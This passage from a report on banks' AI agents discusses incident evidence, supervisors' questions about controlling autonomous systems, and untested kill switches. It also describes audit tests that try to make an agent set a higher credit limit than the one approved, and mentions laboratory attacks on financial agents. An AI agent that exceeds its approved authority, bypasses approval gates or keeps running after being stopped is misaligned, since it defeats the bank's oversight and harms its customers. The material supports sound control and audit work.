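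Failures of internal agents are much harder to find. The News International reports that no bank has suffered an incident like the one at Hugging Face. The closest documented case is the identity-checking system described by Guda and colleagues, which had excessive permissions and an outdated policy.

This clean record is limited evidence that the agents are safe. Even if 26 large banks, just over half of those Evident tracks, had each run agents for a full year without a serious incident, the true rate of serious incidents could still be as high as 11% per bank per year, at 95% confidence. Most of these agents are also new and have limited permissions, so their record is a poor guide to what would happen if banks gave them more authority.

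Banks have little reason to publicise their failures. A wrong credit limit looks the same in the accounts whether an officer or an AI agent caused it, and a bank that quietly corrects the error may never classify it as an AI incident.

### What supervisors were asking in autumn 2026

Three US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were questioning banks about advanced AI in October. According to Anand and colleagues' unnamed sources, the regulators asked whether banks use technology developed in China, use agents for cyber defence, and can control increasingly autonomous systems.

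How quickly a bank can answer the first question depends partly on its records. A bank whose register names the exact model behind each agent can answer in minutes, whereas one that bought its agents from several vendors may not know the answer. Agents for cyber defence warrant a separate question because the broad access they need to detect attacks also makes them valuable to an attacker.

The question about control is the hardest, and a test result would answer it far more convincingly than a policy document. For the credit renewal, a bank could show that the gate blocked all 500 limit changes that testers requested without approval, and that staff disconnected the agent within two minutes during a drill.

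European supervisors have concentrated more on cyberattacks and recovery. In July the European Central Bank told banks to fix AI-related gaps in their cybersecurity by 31 October (Pape, 2026, *ECB tells banks*). The order covered the European units of the American banks JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley. In October, as supervisors pressed for better recovery plans, an unnamed executive at a large European bank told Reuters of fears that AI could do major damage to banking and markets within six months. Nobody can check that forecast, but it helps explain why supervisors did not want to wait for new legislation.

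Nikhil Rathi, the chief executive of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, said in June that legislation "will never keep up" with AI. Rathi wants the regulator to rely more on judgement, with detailed rules only in some areas. PYMNTS reports that the regulator is also exploring agents as a "first responder" in its own market monitoring, which would give it some direct experience of the problems it asks firms about.

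US federal banking agencies left AI agents out of their model risk guidance, but a group of state attorneys general wanted Congress to regulate agentic AI more closely, Pape (2026) reported in September in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. Until Congress acts, a bank learns what supervisors expect mostly from its examiners' questions, which other banks may never hear.

### How many firms have working controls

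Most surveys measure how many firms use AI but not whether those firms can control it. Rathi put the share of UK financial firms using or adopting AI at more than 80%. According to Singh, Malaysia's central bank gave a figure of more than 70% for institutions there. Both figures include older and simpler forms of AI. The Cambridge survey is more relevant because it covered agents, but it too measured only their use.

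Singh mentions a June 2026 review in which most of the US banks surveyed had no tested procedure for shutting down their generative AI. This would be worrying, but Singh doesn't name the review or give its sample size. The sample size matters because if six of ten banks lacked a tested procedure, the true share could be between about 26% and 88%, whereas 600 of 1,000 would narrow the range to between 57% and 63%. The claim also covers generative AI in general, including chatbots that a bank can switch off with little disruption.

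A better survey would ask when the bank last stopped an agent in production, how long that took, and whether anything the agent had started kept running. Many banks that report having a "kill switch" might struggle to answer these questions.

Outside testing of banks' own installations is even scarcer. Researchers have attacked agents in simulated financial workflows, as in the FinVault tests, but those results cover models and defences in a laboratory and don't show whether a particular bank's gate has an overlooked bypass. For the US banks in the Reuters report, the SAFR pilots and Bank of Singapore's agent, the public evidence is almost entirely statements from the firms, their partners or unnamed insiders.

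Auditors are used to checking individual steps, such as whether a payment matches its authorisation. Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, says that with an agent they must also test its authority, the transitions between actions and the full path of execution, "including the unexpected paths". For the bakery, testing the individual steps would confirm that an officer approved a limit and that the system recorded a new one. A test of the whole path would also try to make the agent set a limit of $80,000 when the officer had approved $60,000. Like Szpruch and colleagues, Dimitriadis would repeat such tests after important changes. A bank's internal auditors could start these tests now, and an outside assessor could publish the results without revealing how to defeat the controls.
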